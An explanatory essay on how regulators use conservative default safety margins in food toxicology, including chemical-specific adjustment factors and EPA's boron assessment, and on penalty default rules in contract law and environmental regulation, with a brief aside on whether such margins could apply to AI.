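# Conservative default margins as penalty rules that evidence can displace

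## Default margins and why regulators use them

A default margin is a standard allowance for safety that a regulator applies unless specific evidence justifies another value. Food toxicology supplies a well-documented example. Suppose a company wants to sell a new additive and has one long-term study, in rats. Rats that ate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day showed no harm, and rats on the next dose up did. Nobody has tested the additive on people. The regulator divides the 10 milligrams by 10, in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others:

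$$\text{limit} = \frac{10}{10 \times 10} = 0.1 \text{ mg per kg of body weight a day}$$

For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, that comes to 7 milligrams a day.

Toxicologists call the starting dose the point of departure and each number they divide it by an uncertainty factor ("safety factor" in older texts). The default combined factor is 100. *Re‐evaluation of sodium nitrate (E 251) and potassium nitrate (E 252)*, a European food-safety review from 2017, describes how the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a panel run by the UN's food agency and the World Health Organization (WHO), applied this factor to nitrate. Rats tolerated 370 milligrams per kilogram a day, and JECFA divided that dose by 100 to get a limit of 3.7.

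According to WHO's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005), the first factor of ten converts a harmless dose for a small group of fairly uniform laboratory animals into a harmless dose for an average healthy person, and the second converts that into a harmless dose for a susceptible person. Toxicologists later split each factor of ten into smaller factors, so that data on one chemical could replace part of it. According to Wilson's *Default and Inference Options* (1998), staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimate the intake of a heavy consumer, at the 90th percentile of the population, and treat the additive as safe if that intake falls below the resulting limit.

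The point of departure can be too high. Researchers report "no harm" at a dose when they detect no adverse difference between dosed and undosed animals, and with few animals they miss differences that a bigger study would reveal. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, note that studies with fewer doses and less statistical power generally yield higher no-effect doses, and that some of these doses are associated with effects as large as 25%. So a company that runs a weak study can end up with a looser limit. Assessors can avoid this by using a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the results, find the dose that produces a chosen response, such as 5%, and start from the lower confidence bound on that dose. A small study gives a wide interval and therefore a low starting dose, so the company has a reason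 to run a better study.

### Where the hundred came from

*Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) traces the safety factor to two FDA scientists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, who proposed it in 1954. Lehman and Fitzhugh were concerned that people might be more sensitive than animals, that people differ from one another, that some people are ill while laboratory animals are healthy, and that the many additives in a diet might reinforce one another.

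JECFA took up the same factor of 100 at a meeting in Geneva in June 1957. The committee's list of reasons, reproduced in WHO's *Principles for the Safety Assessment of Food Additives and Contaminants in Food* (1987), added two: far more people would eat an additive than the number of animals it had been tested on, and nobody could estimate human intake well. JECFA endorsed the factor "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary", as Martin and colleagues quote it, so the factor was a default from the start of its international use.

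Regulators kept the factor of 100 but only later explained it as ten times ten. Martin and colleagues date this explanation to somewhere between the 1970s and the early 1980s, and they point out that the earlier concern about additives acting together disappeared along the way. In 1981 JECFA's sister panel on pesticide residues considered such combined effects and decided not to change its method, because the possible interactions were unlimited and the data scarce. It did not argue that the factor of 100 already included enough margin to cover them.

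Martin and colleagues call the original choice arbitrary. That seems historically fair, though an arbitrary number can still work well enough, and later scientists did look for data to test it. In 1987 WHO described standardised factors as a "crude procedure", given how widely toxic responses vary. In its 2005 guidance, WHO said that the use of 100 reflects common practice and does not necessarily mean that 100 is the ideal value.

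### Why agencies want a standard number at all

An assessor who has only a rat study must assume something about how rats and people differ in sensitivity. If she doesn't divide the rat dose by anything, she has assumed a factor of 1, which is a biological claim that the two species are equally sensitive. That claim is probably wrong. Dourson and Stara cite a comparison of six pesticides in which people were more sensitive than rats to single doses, relative to body weight, by factors from 1.9 to 100, with an average of about 11. In six comparisons of long-term doses, the factors ranged from 0.58 to 9.4 and averaged about 2.9. These samples are small, and rats were the more sensitive species in at least one comparison, but a factor of 1 is below the first range and near the bottom of the second.

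The same problem turns up throughout an assessment. *Options for Dealing with Uncertainties*, an appendix from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists about a dozen questions that assessors must answer, usually without direct data, before they can finish the calculation. The questions include which animal study to rely on, how to get from a short study to a lifetime of exposure, and how much people vary.

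Regulators also have to make decisions before the research is done. The National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* (1994) considered the 189 hazardous air pollutants that the US Congress had listed for regulation. There wasn't enough money or data to assess each one fully, so the committee recommended cheap, cautious screening first, followed by closer work where the results warranted it.

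Defaults also promote consistency. The same committee feared that without uniform guidelines, officials would choose their assumptions to suit the outcome, depending on whether regulating a given substance looked politically feasible. Written defaults make that harder and let companies predict what the agency will do. Wilson suggests that defaults are also instructions that let senior officials control decisions they do not make themselves. In the late 1990s, the FDA was deciding on more than 100 food additives a year and had in effect delegated those decisions to career staff. It did not delegate decisions on food contaminants, which numbered fewer than five a year. Wilson presents his explanation as a postulate supported by some observations, and it fits the pattern he reports.

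The National Academies appendix describes two alternatives to defaults: experts could judge every case afresh, or they could present the full range of estimates from every plausible model. Case-by-case judgement makes the best use of the evidence but leads to inconsistency and prolonged argument. The full range gives a more honest picture of what scientists know, but there is no settled way to turn it into a limit. Defaults also have a drawback, because rigid guidelines can displace scientific judgement. For vitamins and minerals, the appendix recommends case-by-case judgement instead of preset defaults. WHO's 1987 principles help explain why a hundredfold margin would be unsuitable for these nutrients. Vitamins A and D and iron can become toxic at less than ten times the amount a person should eat, so dividing the toxic dose by 100 would set a limit low enough to cause deficiency.

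### Three aims, and why they call for different numbers

A regulator who picks a number to stand in for missing data might want it to be accurate in the typical case. She might want it to protect people while the truth is unknown, so it has to be accurate or too strict in nearly every case. Or she might want it to be unwelcome enough that someone collects the missing data.

Dourson and Stara's figures show how far matching the typical case can lie from protecting people. They looked at what happens when a regulator has only a short animal study, of about three months, and needs to guess the harmless dose over a lifetime. From 52 comparisons in rats and dogs they calculated how much lower the dose from a two-year study was than the dose from the short one. The average ratio was about 2. About 96% of the ratios were below 10. A regulator who wants the typical answer should divide by 2, and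 one who wants protection can defend 10. With the two usual tens also in place, that is the difference between a total factor of 200 and one of 1,000, and so between limits that differ fivefold. (The protective figure is itself uncertain. In a different series of 41 comparisons that they cite, no ratio reached 3 or only just did, so 3 would have protected about as well as 10.)

How large a margin must be to make someone produce data depends on things outside toxicology. If heavy consumers of the earlier additive would take in 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day, above its limit of 0.1, the company cannot sell it as planned. It might then pay for studies to find out whether people are less sensitive than the default allows for. Here the factor of 100 both protects consumers and gives the company a reason to produce data.

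Now suppose heavy consumers would take in only 0.04. The company is already under the limit, so it gains nothing from further testing. WHO's 2005 guidance considers this sensible, because more sophisticated data are not worth the animals, volunteers and money when the gap between the no-effect dose and human exposure is very large. A regulator who still wanted the data would have to divide by more than 250 to put the company over the limit, and nothing known about rats or people would justify that number. A factor can also be large enough to pressure a company to test but too small to protect people. In the case where intake was 0.2, any factor above 50 would have created that pressure, but a factor of 60 might not have been enough to protect anybody.

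JECFA comes close to setting margins to obtain data when it uses temporary limits. Sometimes the committee is confident that an additive is safe for the few years that further studies would take, but not for a lifetime. It then often sets a temporary limit, usually with the safety factor doubled, and states which studies it wants and by when. The limit for the additive in the example would drop from 0.1 to 0.05. The doubling is partly ordinary caution about limited data, but the list of studies and the deadline also make it a demand for more. WHO reported in 1987 that the approach had encouraged necessary research without creating any known safety problems. It also reported that in many cases the timetables slipped, that JECFA had to extend temporary limits for long periods, and that it withdrew some limits when no data came. This is weak evidence that the doubling itself encouraged research,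 because the judgement comes from a group that included JECFA's own members and gives no counts. The prospect of losing the limit altogether may also have influenced companies more than the doubling did.

Legal scholars have a name for a fallback rule that lawmakers deliberately set against a party so that it will reveal or produce information to escape the rule: a penalty default. Toxicologists mostly do not use the term, though some of them have the idea. Martin and colleagues argue that precautionary regulation should give an incentive to generate better data. The National Academies committee of 1994 listed scientific validity, protection of public health and incentives for research as separate objectives for anyone choosing defaults, and warned that objectives of this kind can conflict. Its members could not agree on how to balance them. (A good part of that disagreement was about how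 cautious a default should be.)

### Fixed margins and margins that evidence can replace

A default margin gives a company a reason to produce data only if the data can change the margin. Some safety rules don't allow for this. Wilson mentions one in US food law, which bars any additive found "to induce cancer when ingested". A company would gain nothing under that rule by proving that the risk is negligible at the doses people eat, so it has no reason to do the research. A fixed hundredfold margin would likewise give companies no reason to study species differences, because the factor for differences between rats and people would stay at 10 whatever the research found.

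WHO's 1987 principles say that the default safety factor of 100 in food toxicology "should not be considered immutable" and give grounds for changing it. If toxicologists have data on how people respond to a substance, those data take precedence over the animal study, and a factor of 10 may be enough. If the studies are limited, a factor above 100 may be needed. Anyone who wants a different factor has to persuade the agency, and the default applies until they do. There is disagreement about how much persuasion an agency should require. Wilson distinguishes assumptions that an analyst should adjust for any relevant information from "hard" defaults, which an analyst may set aside only on strong evidence.

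Replacing a default does not always loosen the limit. In the nitrate case, JECFA also calculated a limit based on nitrite, the more toxic substance into which the human body converts part of the nitrate it takes in. Using human data on the conversion, it calculated an equivalent no-effect dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram for people who convert a lot. Because that figure already allowed for differences among people, JECFA considered a factor of 10 sufficient. This gave a limit of 4 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 3.7 using the default. The limit hardly changed because the factor was nine-tenths smaller but the starting dose was lower by almost the same proportion. Under WHO's 2005 guidance, a factor calculated from chemical data can be anywhere from below 1 to well above the default it replaces, so a company that pays for a study to escape the default margin may end up with a larger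 one.

It is unclear whether replaceable margins lead companies to produce data despite that gamble, or whether companies often accept the default or drop the product instead. It is also unclear whether such margins would suit artificial intelligence, where developers likewise know far more about their systems than regulators do. Toxicologists have a measured dose to divide by 100, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for AI.

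## Penalty defaults in contract law and regulation

The idea of a penalty default comes from contract law. A contract rarely covers everything that can go wrong, and when the parties disagree about something they left open, a court has to fill the gap. Lawyers call the rule it applies a default rule, because the parties could have agreed on something else. Often the sensible default is the term most parties would have wanted (a "majoritarian" default), since it saves them the trouble of negotiating one.

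In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described penalty defaults as "purposefully set at what the parties would not want" (quoted in Karkkainen, *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, 2006). One party may know about a risk and keep quiet so that the other side ends up carrying it, and a default that suits the informed party lets that continue. Under a penalty default, the informed party has to speak up to get better terms.

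### Hadley v Baxendale with numbers

Ayres and Gertner's main example was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill could not run without a replacement crankshaft, the shipment was late, and the miller sued the carrier for his lost profits. The court held that a customer could not recover such losses unless the carrier had known of the special circumstances.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a carrier has ten customers. Nine would lose £50 if a parcel came late, and the tenth, a miller, would lose £1,000. The carrier cannot tell the miller from the others. A trip costs him £20, and one parcel in ten arrives late. For another £40 he can send a dedicated rider, which cuts the chance of delay to one in a hundred. Competition keeps his prices at cost, and negotiating special terms takes £10 worth of a customer's time.

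Suppose the law makes the carrier pay for every loss that a delay causes. He has to charge everyone the same price, so he adds the average expected loss to the cost of the trip:

$$20 + 0.1 \times (0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 34.50$$

The miller pays £34.50 and has full cover. If he explained his situation, the carrier would send the rider and charge him £70, which is £20 for the trip, £40 for the rider and £10 for the remaining risk. Negotiating would cost another £10, bringing the total to £80, so the miller says nothing. The other nine customers each pay £9.50 more than their own risk warrants. The carrier doesn't send the rider, who would have prevented £90 of expected loss for £40.

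Under the *Hadley* rule, the carrier owes a silent customer only the ordinary £50, so the standard price falls to £25. A miller who stays silent pays that £25 and also bears a one-in-ten chance of an uncompensated £950 loss, which adds an expected loss of £95. Speaking up still costs him £80, so he now chooses to do it.

| Rule | What the miller does | Price | Expected loss not covered | Negotiation | Total |
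|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier pays for all losses | Stays silent | £34.50 | £0 | £0 | £34.50 |
| Carrier pays for all losses | Discloses | £70 | £0 | £10 | £80 |
| Carrier pays for ordinary losses only | Stays silent | £25 | £95 | £0 | £120 |
| Carrier pays for ordinary losses only | Discloses | £70 | £0 | £10 | £80 |

The result depends on the cost of negotiating. If special terms cost only £5 to arrange, each of the nine ordinary customers would gain £4.50 under full liability by asking for limited cover at £25. The carrier could then infer that the one customer who hadn't asked had a lot to lose. It could identify that customer under either rule, but full liability would require nine negotiations and *Hadley* only one.

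Barry Adler showed in *Questionable Ascent* (1999) that a customer with unusually high losses can also gain by staying silent under a penalty default, because losses are uncertain. Suppose a delay costs an ordinary customer £50 half the time and nothing otherwise. The miller always loses at least £50, so he collects the standard £50 twice as often as ordinary customers do, for the same price. In this example they subsidise him by £2.25 a trip, and he loses the subsidy if he reveals himself. That is far too little to keep this miller quiet, but it might be enough for a customer whose losses were only slightly above the ordinary. Ayres and Gertner accepted the point in *Majoritarian Defaults*, but added that the difficulty of drawing out information with one kind of penalty default is no argument for majoritarian defaults. Adler, in *Hadley Reprise*, agreed "emphatically" that penalty defaults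 can draw out information in some circumstances, perhaps a broad range of them. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how often this happens.

### Whether contract law has any

A more basic objection is that courts don't make penalty defaults. Posner (2006) took that position without qualification in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. Ayres (2006) replied in the same journal issue, in *Ya-Huh*, that there are penalty defaults and that there should be.

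*Hadley* can be read as a majoritarian rule or as a penalty default. In the example above, nine customers out of ten prefer the *Hadley* rule because it saves them £9.50 a trip. *Contract Law* (2018), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, defines penalty defaults as terms that most parties would not have wanted, and by that definition *Hadley* looks majoritarian. Boardman (2024), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, requires only that the term be undesirable to at least one of the parties. *Hadley* meets that definition because the miller finds the term very undesirable. The miller speaks up whichever label is right. Geis, in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, compares the two readings and uses data to estimate how widely buyers differ in what they stand to lose. That seems a better way to choose between rules than debating which label applies.

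Boardman's prime candidate for a penalty default is *contra proferentem*, the rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. An insurer that writes a vague exclusion may have to pay claims it meant to exclude, which gives it a reason to write a clear one. She says that scholars have proposed the rule as a penalty default but never agreed that it is one, and that they still disagree about which rules, if any, qualify.

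Posner and Ayres had been arguing about related matters for some years. In his encyclopedia survey *Contract Remedies*, Posner reported the view that *Hadley* encourages customers to reveal how much they value performance, but he thought theoretical and empirical ambiguities weakened it. In 2003 he argued that the economic analysis of contract law had failed by its own standard. Ayres replied in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship* that it was a straw man to suppose leading scholars were trying to predict what the law currently says. He thought their achievement was to give lawmakers better advice, including a richer theory of how to choose a default.

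The claim that penalty defaults should exist matters more for regulation than the claim that they already exist in contract law, because a legislature can deliberately write a harsh default even if no judge ever has. But if Posner is right, the legislature cannot point to a record of success in contract law, so evidence that the mechanism works has to come from regulation.

### From contracts to regulation

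Ayres and John Braithwaite applied the idea to regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they urged a scheme that let firms contract around defaults of either kind. Karkkainen, an environmental lawyer at the University of Minnesota, credits them as the first to apply the concept to regulation but says they left it largely undeveloped. He tries to develop it in his 2006 article.

Karkkainen defines a regulatory penalty default as a harsh rule that applies unless the firm wins approval for an acceptable alternative. Ideally, the regulator approves only alternatives that protect the environment at least as well as the harsh rule would. Most environmental rules are instead direct orders, such as a limit on how much of a pollutant a factory may discharge.

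The US Endangered Species Act shows how this can work. The Act bars landowners from harming listed animals, and regulations extend "harm" to damaging the places where the animals live, so the presence of a rare butterfly can stop a housing development. Developers on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, faced this problem in 1982 and offered to build on less land, set most of the rest aside as a reserve, clear invasive plants and pay for the upkeep. A two-year biological study had found that the butterflies would lose their habitat even if nobody built there. The wildlife agency liked the plan but had no power to accept it, and Congress amended the Act to allow such deals.

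Karkkainen's other examples are more varied:

- California's Proposition 65 makes businesses warn people whom they expose to listed toxic chemicals, unless they can show that the risk is insignificant.
- The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies write a long impact statement for any project with significant environmental effects. Agencies often avoid this by adding measures that bring the effects below "significant".
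- A 1984 law set dates after which nobody could dispose of various hazardous wastes on land unless the waste had met treatment standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write the standards before the dates arrived.
- The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to impose a federal plan on any state that has no approved plan of its own.

In the last three, the pressure falls mainly on a government body. The 1984 law is perhaps the clearest success among them, because the EPA met every deadline after doing very little for a decade. But an agency's fear of disrupting the economy differs from a company's fear of losing a product, and only Proposition 65 and the Endangered Species Act put most of the pressure on private parties.

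#### Facts that nobody has yet

Ayres and Gertner wanted the informed party to disclose what it already knew. Karkkainen argues that a harsh default can also induce a firm to produce new information when it doesn't have the facts but is best placed to find them. He thinks firms are often in this position in environmental regulation. The food company in the opening example is in the same position, because it has a rat study but doesn't know how people would respond.

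The extension is plausible, but it changes the problem in at least three ways. The miller knows his losses before he decides whether to disclose them, so he can compare £80 with £120 and be certain of the answer. A firm has to pay for a study before it learns the result, which may be bad, so it has to weigh the cost of the study against the chance that the study helps.

Silence is also harder to interpret in chemical regulation than in contract law. Under the *Hadley* rule, a carrier can reasonably take a silent customer for an ordinary one. A firm that stays silent about its chemical may know that it is dangerous, may never have checked, or may have decided that the product wasn't worth the price of a study. A regulator who assumes the worst will sometimes be wrong, although that may be the safer mistake.

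Contract and safety defaults also draw out different kinds of information. The miller discloses bad news about his own risk because doing so gets him cover. A firm under a harsh safety default wants to give the regulator good news, because that loosens the limit. If its study finds that people are *more* sensitive to the additive than the default allows for, the default gives it no reason to hand the study over. A default margin therefore draws out favourable evidence much better than unfavourable evidence, and a regulator who wants both needs an additional measure, such as a duty to report every study.

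### Where the analogy strains

A carrier who accepts too low an estimate of the miller's losses and promises full cover loses his own money, so he has every reason to ask questions. A regulator negotiates for other people. If she accepts a weak study and loosens a limit, any harm falls on the people who eat the additive, and they may never find out. Karkkainen's requirement that the alternative be as good as the default is meant to protect them, but somebody still has to judge whether the alternative is as good.

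That judgement often rests on evidence from the party that wants to escape the default. The EPA reviews state air plans mainly on information that the states supply, including incomplete lists of pollution sources and uncertain models. Karkkainen accepts that states may have the opportunity and motive to forecast cleaner air than they will get. Federal agencies can also avoid an impact statement by promising to limit the environmental damage, but the courts have not treated such promises as clearly binding, and usually nobody checks afterwards whether the measures worked.

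The impact-statement case has another weakness because the default is itself the duty to gather information. An agency that escapes this duty has taken some account of the environment, but it knows less about its project than it would have learned by preparing a full statement. Karkkainen thinks the result may still be good for the environment, since agencies design less harmful projects. But the default rewards agencies for gathering less information. A default margin is better in this respect because escaping it requires data.

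Regulators can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the firms they regulate. Karkkainen cites critics of negotiated regulation who expect powerful firms to dominate the bargaining and skew the results. In response, he proposes letting a central authority reopen arrangements that fail and letting citizens sue. That seems right but incomplete, since a central authority can be captured too.

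The opposite danger is that the regulator has too much power. A miller who dislikes one carrier's terms can try another, but a landowner has only one wildlife agency to deal with. Some Californian landowners thought the "voluntary" negotiations over endangered species looked like extortion. Karkkainen concedes that there is a fine line between a principled penalty default and extortion. A harsh default is easier to defend if the regulator can give a reason for it beyond making someone talk, and a margin based on what scientists know about species differences at least has such a reason.

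### When a penalty default can work

Taken together, the miller's numbers and Karkkainen's cases suggest four conditions.

A penalty default works only if it costs the firm more than getting out of it would. If the miller stood to lose £500 instead of £1,000, staying silent under *Hadley* would cost him £70 and speaking up would cost £75, so he would keep quiet. Likewise, the food company whose customers already eat less than the default limit has no reason to test. Enforcement matters as much as the wording of the rule. For years the wildlife agency enforced the habitat rules patchily, and few landowners applied for a permit because those who built quietly had a good chance of escaping its notice. The threat may not need to be precise. Karkkainen thinks that states fear a federal air plan mostly because they don't know what would be in it. But a threat loses force when people doubt that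 the regulator can carry it out. Some critics say the EPA could never write plans for all the states if many of them refused at once.

**A penalty default works best when the firm can learn the truth more cheaply than anyone else.** A company usually knows its own processes and products better than the agency does. Where it doesn't, a harsh default may produce very little knowledge. For example, US law requires states to set pollution caps for lakes and rivers that fail to meet water-quality standards. This takes detailed data and sophisticated models, which severely strain most states' budgets. Some states responded by aggressively cleaning up the water before they had to do the analysis. That may be good for the water, but it would not have helped a regulator who needed the analysis.

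**Firms must be able to escape the penalty.** Few landowners used the 1982 amendment for many years, partly because a conservation plan was expensive and partly because the approval standards were so vague that they couldn't tell whether a plan would succeed. The Clean Air Act is clearer because it sets numerical air-quality targets that a state's plan has to meet. Although uncertainty about the penalty may push a firm to act, the firm has a reason not to try if it can't tell how to escape.

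In the 1990s the Interior Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, made these habitat plans the centre of his policy, and the prospect of protection for a small songbird threatened building across much of southern California. By September 2001 landowners and others had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. This is decent evidence that a penalty default can start to work long after Congress creates a way out of it. But the threat became more serious as the government became keener to make deals, so it's hard to say which did more to produce the plans.

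Regulation should not reward firms for withholding information, but ordinary regulation usually does. Karkkainen (2008), in *Framing Rules*, points out that an activity is normally legal until an agency justifies restricting it, and that the agency has to find the evidence. A firm with worrying data therefore has little reason to share it, and may have reason not to collect it. It can also disclose only the helpful part, or overwhelm the agency with data to slow it down. Once a rule exists, firms treat the cost of complying as already spent and see new research mainly as a way of reopening the question. Of the 82,000 synthetic chemicals on the EPA's inventory, only a small fraction had undergone even the most basic toxicity screening.

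A harsh default changes this only if it applies before the firm submits its evidence. If a company can keep selling a product for years under an old, loose limit while it prepares that evidence, it gains from delay. The 1984 waste law addressed this by setting dates on which its prohibitions would begin. Some permit schemes instead treat a permit as granted if the agency fails to decide in time. A firm under such a scheme can benefit from a slow review, and so from sending the agency more documents than it can review in time.

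## How chemical data replace the tenfold factors

WHO's 2005 guidance sets out a method for working out which data on a chemical would change a default factor of 100, and by how much. The method splits each factor of ten into two smaller factors, and good data on the chemical can replace any of the resulting four. WHO calls the replacement a chemical-specific adjustment factor, or CSAF.

### The four parts of the hundred

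One part of each tenfold factor covers toxicokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a chemical. The other part covers toxicodynamics, which is what the chemical does to the tissue it reaches. People can differ in both. One person may clear a chemical slowly, so that more of it reaches her liver, while another person's liver may be damaged by a smaller amount.

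| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between rats and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The 4.0 has a basis in physiology. Relative to their weight, rats pump more blood through the heart, liver and kidneys than people do, so they usually clear chemicals faster. *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience* (2017), a review by experts from WHO's Chemical Risk Assessment Network, connects the number to a rule about body size. Blood flow rises roughly with body weight to the power of three-quarters, so the flow per kilogram is lower in bigger animals. For a person of 70 kilograms and a rat of 250 grams, the difference is

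$$\left(\frac{70}{0.25}\right)^{1/4} \approx 4.1$$

The same calculation for a 30-gram mouse gives about 7, so the default of 4 suits rats better than mice. With that default, keeping the product at ten leaves a factor of 2.5 for toxicodynamics.

The even split for differences among people has a weaker basis. In 1993 Andrew Renwick, a toxicologist at the University of Southampton, proposed dividing the tenfold factors after analysing a limited number of chemicals, most of them medicines. His data suggested that people vary more in how their bodies handle a chemical (toxicokinetics) than in how their tissues respond to it (toxicodynamics), so he gave toxicokinetics the larger share. In 1994 a WHO group decided that the data were too limited to justify an uneven split and gave each part the square root of ten. Renwick and a colleague later supported the even split with a larger analysis of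 60 chemicals for toxicokinetics and 49 effects for toxicodynamics, though neither analysis settles whether ten is the right total.

WHO multiplies the four parts to get a composite factor:

$$\text{composite} = A_K \times A_D \times H_K \times H_D$$

*A* stands for the step from animals to humans, *H* for differences among humans, *K* for toxicokinetics and *D* for toxicodynamics. Each term keeps its default value until data replace it. With no data, the composite factor is the usual 100.

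The additive in the opening example had a harmless dose in rats of 10 milligrams per kilogram, a limit of 0.1, and heavy consumers who would take in 0.2. Suppose the company measures the additive in the blood of rats and volunteers and finds that the same dose per kilogram produces the same exposure in both. The factor of 4.0 becomes 1, the composite falls to 25, and the limit rises to 0.4. That is above what heavy consumers would take in, so the company can sell its product. If the same dose instead produces twelve times as much exposure in people as in rats, the factor becomes 12, the composite rises to 300, and the limit falls to about 0.03.

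A good result may raise the limit less than the company hopes. Suppose the limit of 0.1 protects the liver, and the additive also harms rats' kidneys, but only above 15 milligrams per kilogram. If a breakdown product causes the kidney damage and nobody has measured that product in people, the full factor of 100 still applies to the kidneys and gives a limit of 0.15. Even after the company cuts the liver factor to a quarter, the kidney limit keeps it from selling the additive as planned. WHO tells assessors to check whether another effect now sets the limit whenever data reduce the composite factor.

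### From measurements to a factor

The assessor first has to know whether the harm comes from the chemical itself or from something the body turns it into. One clue comes from giving animals a drug that slows the chemical's breakdown. If the harm gets worse, the chemical is probably responsible, and if it lessens, a breakdown product probably is. When nobody can tell, WHO keeps the default unless the available data point to a higher factor. In that case, the assessor should consider using the higher factor, because the default might not protect people. Raising the margin therefore takes less evidence than lowering it.

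The next step is to choose what to measure, usually the peak concentration in the blood, total exposure (the area under the curve of blood concentration against time), or clearance (the volume of blood from which the body removes the chemical each minute). Total exposure equals the absorbed dose divided by clearance, so an animal that clears a chemical half as fast has twice the exposure from the same absorbed dose. Harm that builds up over months normally depends on total exposure. The peak may matter more for carbamate insecticides, which quickly block an enzyme that nerves need. WHO recommends total exposure if the choice is unclear, because species usually differ more in it than in peak concentration.

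To compare species, the assessor uses averages:

$$A_K = \frac{\text{average exposure in people}}{\text{average exposure in animals}}$$

with both at the same dose per kilogram. For toxicodynamics, researchers usually work with tissue samples. They find the concentration that produces an effect of a given size, such as 10%, in animal tissue and divide it by the concentration that does the same in human tissue. The 2017 review gives an example from Health Canada, the Canadian health department, which used a factor of 0.1 for the solvent 2-butoxyethanol after tests of how easily red blood cells burst. That factor treats people as ten times less sensitive than rats.

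The factor for differences among people has to cover those who are unusually vulnerable, so the assessor divides a high percentile of exposure by the typical value rather than comparing averages. Suppose exposure follows a lognormal curve on which someone one standard deviation above the middle has 1.5 times the typical exposure. The factor is then 1.7 at the 90th percentile, 1.9 at the 95th and 2.2 at the 97.5th. WHO offers all three percentiles as options and calls the choice a policy decision. If some group is especially susceptible, the assessor also calculates a separate factor for that group.

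WHO leaves experts to judge case by case whether data are adequate, but it suggests some working rules. About five people and five animals are usually enough for a species comparison, provided the standard error is below roughly 20% of the mean. The volunteers should resemble the population at risk and take the chemical by the route by which people are normally exposed. The animals should receive a dose near the point of departure, and the volunteers a dose near what people will consume. Dose matters because a large dose can overwhelm an enzyme that easily clears a small one. In a first study of a new product, volunteers might take a hundredth of the dose that was harmless in rats. If the results justify a much higher limit, the assessor has to consider whether those results still hold at the higher intake.

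Researchers can ethically give volunteers a tiny, harmless dose of a chemical and track how it moves through the body, but they can't give them a harmful dose. This is one reason data on toxicodynamics are scarce.

Random measurement errors make people look more varied than they are, so a careless study of human variability tends to produce a larger factor, which gives the company a reason to measure well. But in a species comparison, random errors in the averages can raise or lower the factor.

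An assessor can also use a physiologically based model, which represents the body as organs linked by blood flow. She runs the animal version at the point of departure to find how much of the chemical reaches the relevant tissue, then uses the human version to find the intake that would deliver the same amount. That intake becomes the new point of departure, and the factor of 4.0 becomes 1 because the starting dose already reflects the species difference. WHO expects modellers to check their predictions against data they did not use to build the model.

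Some models also include chemical changes inside the target tissue. WHO counts those changes as toxicodynamics, so these models already cover an unknown share of the toxicodynamic factor of 2.5. WHO still keeps the full 2.5 unless someone has modelled the whole path from dose to harm, and it accepts that the result is somewhat too cautious.

### Boron, step by step

In *Boron and Compounds* (2004), EPA set a limit for boron using data for two of the four factors. It started from two studies in which pregnant rats that ate boric acid had lighter offspring. In 1996, Allen and colleagues had combined the results to calculate a benchmark dose for a 5% drop in fetal weight. EPA used the lower bound on that dose, 10.3 milligrams of boron per kilogram a day, as its point of departure.

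The body does not break boron down, and almost all of it leaves in the urine. That makes boron itself the active substance and clearance by the kidneys the natural measure. Pregnant rats cleared 1.00 millilitre a minute and pregnant women 66.1. EPA adjusted these figures for body weight (0.303 and 67.6 kilograms) and for the share of boron absorbed from the gut (95% and 92%):

$$A_K = \frac{1.00 / 0.303}{66.1 / 67.6} \times \frac{0.92}{0.95} \approx 3.3$$

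To account for differences among women, EPA used the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. It divided the average rate in healthy pregnancies by a rate three standard deviations lower. This ratio averaged 1.93 across three studies, and EPA rounded it up to 2.0. An earlier proposal used two standard deviations, which would have given about 1.5. EPA chose three to cover women with very poor kidney function, including some of the 3 to 5% of pregnant women who develop pre-eclampsia.

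EPA had no suitable data on toxicodynamics, so it left both toxicodynamic factors at their defaults. Its *Toxicological Review of Boron and Compounds* (2004) explains why EPA divided the tenfold factor for species differences evenly between toxicokinetics and toxicodynamics instead of using WHO's 4.0 and 2.5. EPA saw some support for a different toxicokinetic default for chemicals like boron, but it had no data on the toxicodynamic half and had not formally reviewed WHO's draft guidance. It therefore considered any uneven split somewhat arbitrary.

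| Part of the factor | EPA's default | With boron data |
|---|---|---|
| Rats to people, toxicokinetics | 3.16 | 3.3 |
| Rats to people, toxicodynamics | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Among people, toxicokinetics | 3.16 | 2.0 |
| Among people, toxicodynamics | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Composite | 100 | 66 |
| Limit before rounding (mg per kg a day) | 0.103 | 0.156 |

The data cut the composite factor by a third, which raised the limit by half. EPA publishes the limit to one significant figure, as 0.2, and this rounding raised it by more than another quarter.

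All of the reduction came from the factor of 2.0 for differences among women. The species comparison slightly increased the composite, because 3.3 is above EPA's default of 3.16. Under WHO's split, the same measurement would have replaced a default of 4.0, and the composite would have been about 52. The value of a study to a company can therefore depend on how the regulator divides the default.

According to EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Boron and Compounds (External Review Draft 2001)* (2001), the borate producer U.S. Borax sent new kinetic data after the draft had gone through internal and external review. EPA rewrote the relevant sections to use the data and had them externally reviewed again. Some of the clearance figures behind the 3.3 came from the company's work, while the 2.0 came from medical studies of kidney function in pregnancy. The species comparison did not by itself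 loosen the limit.

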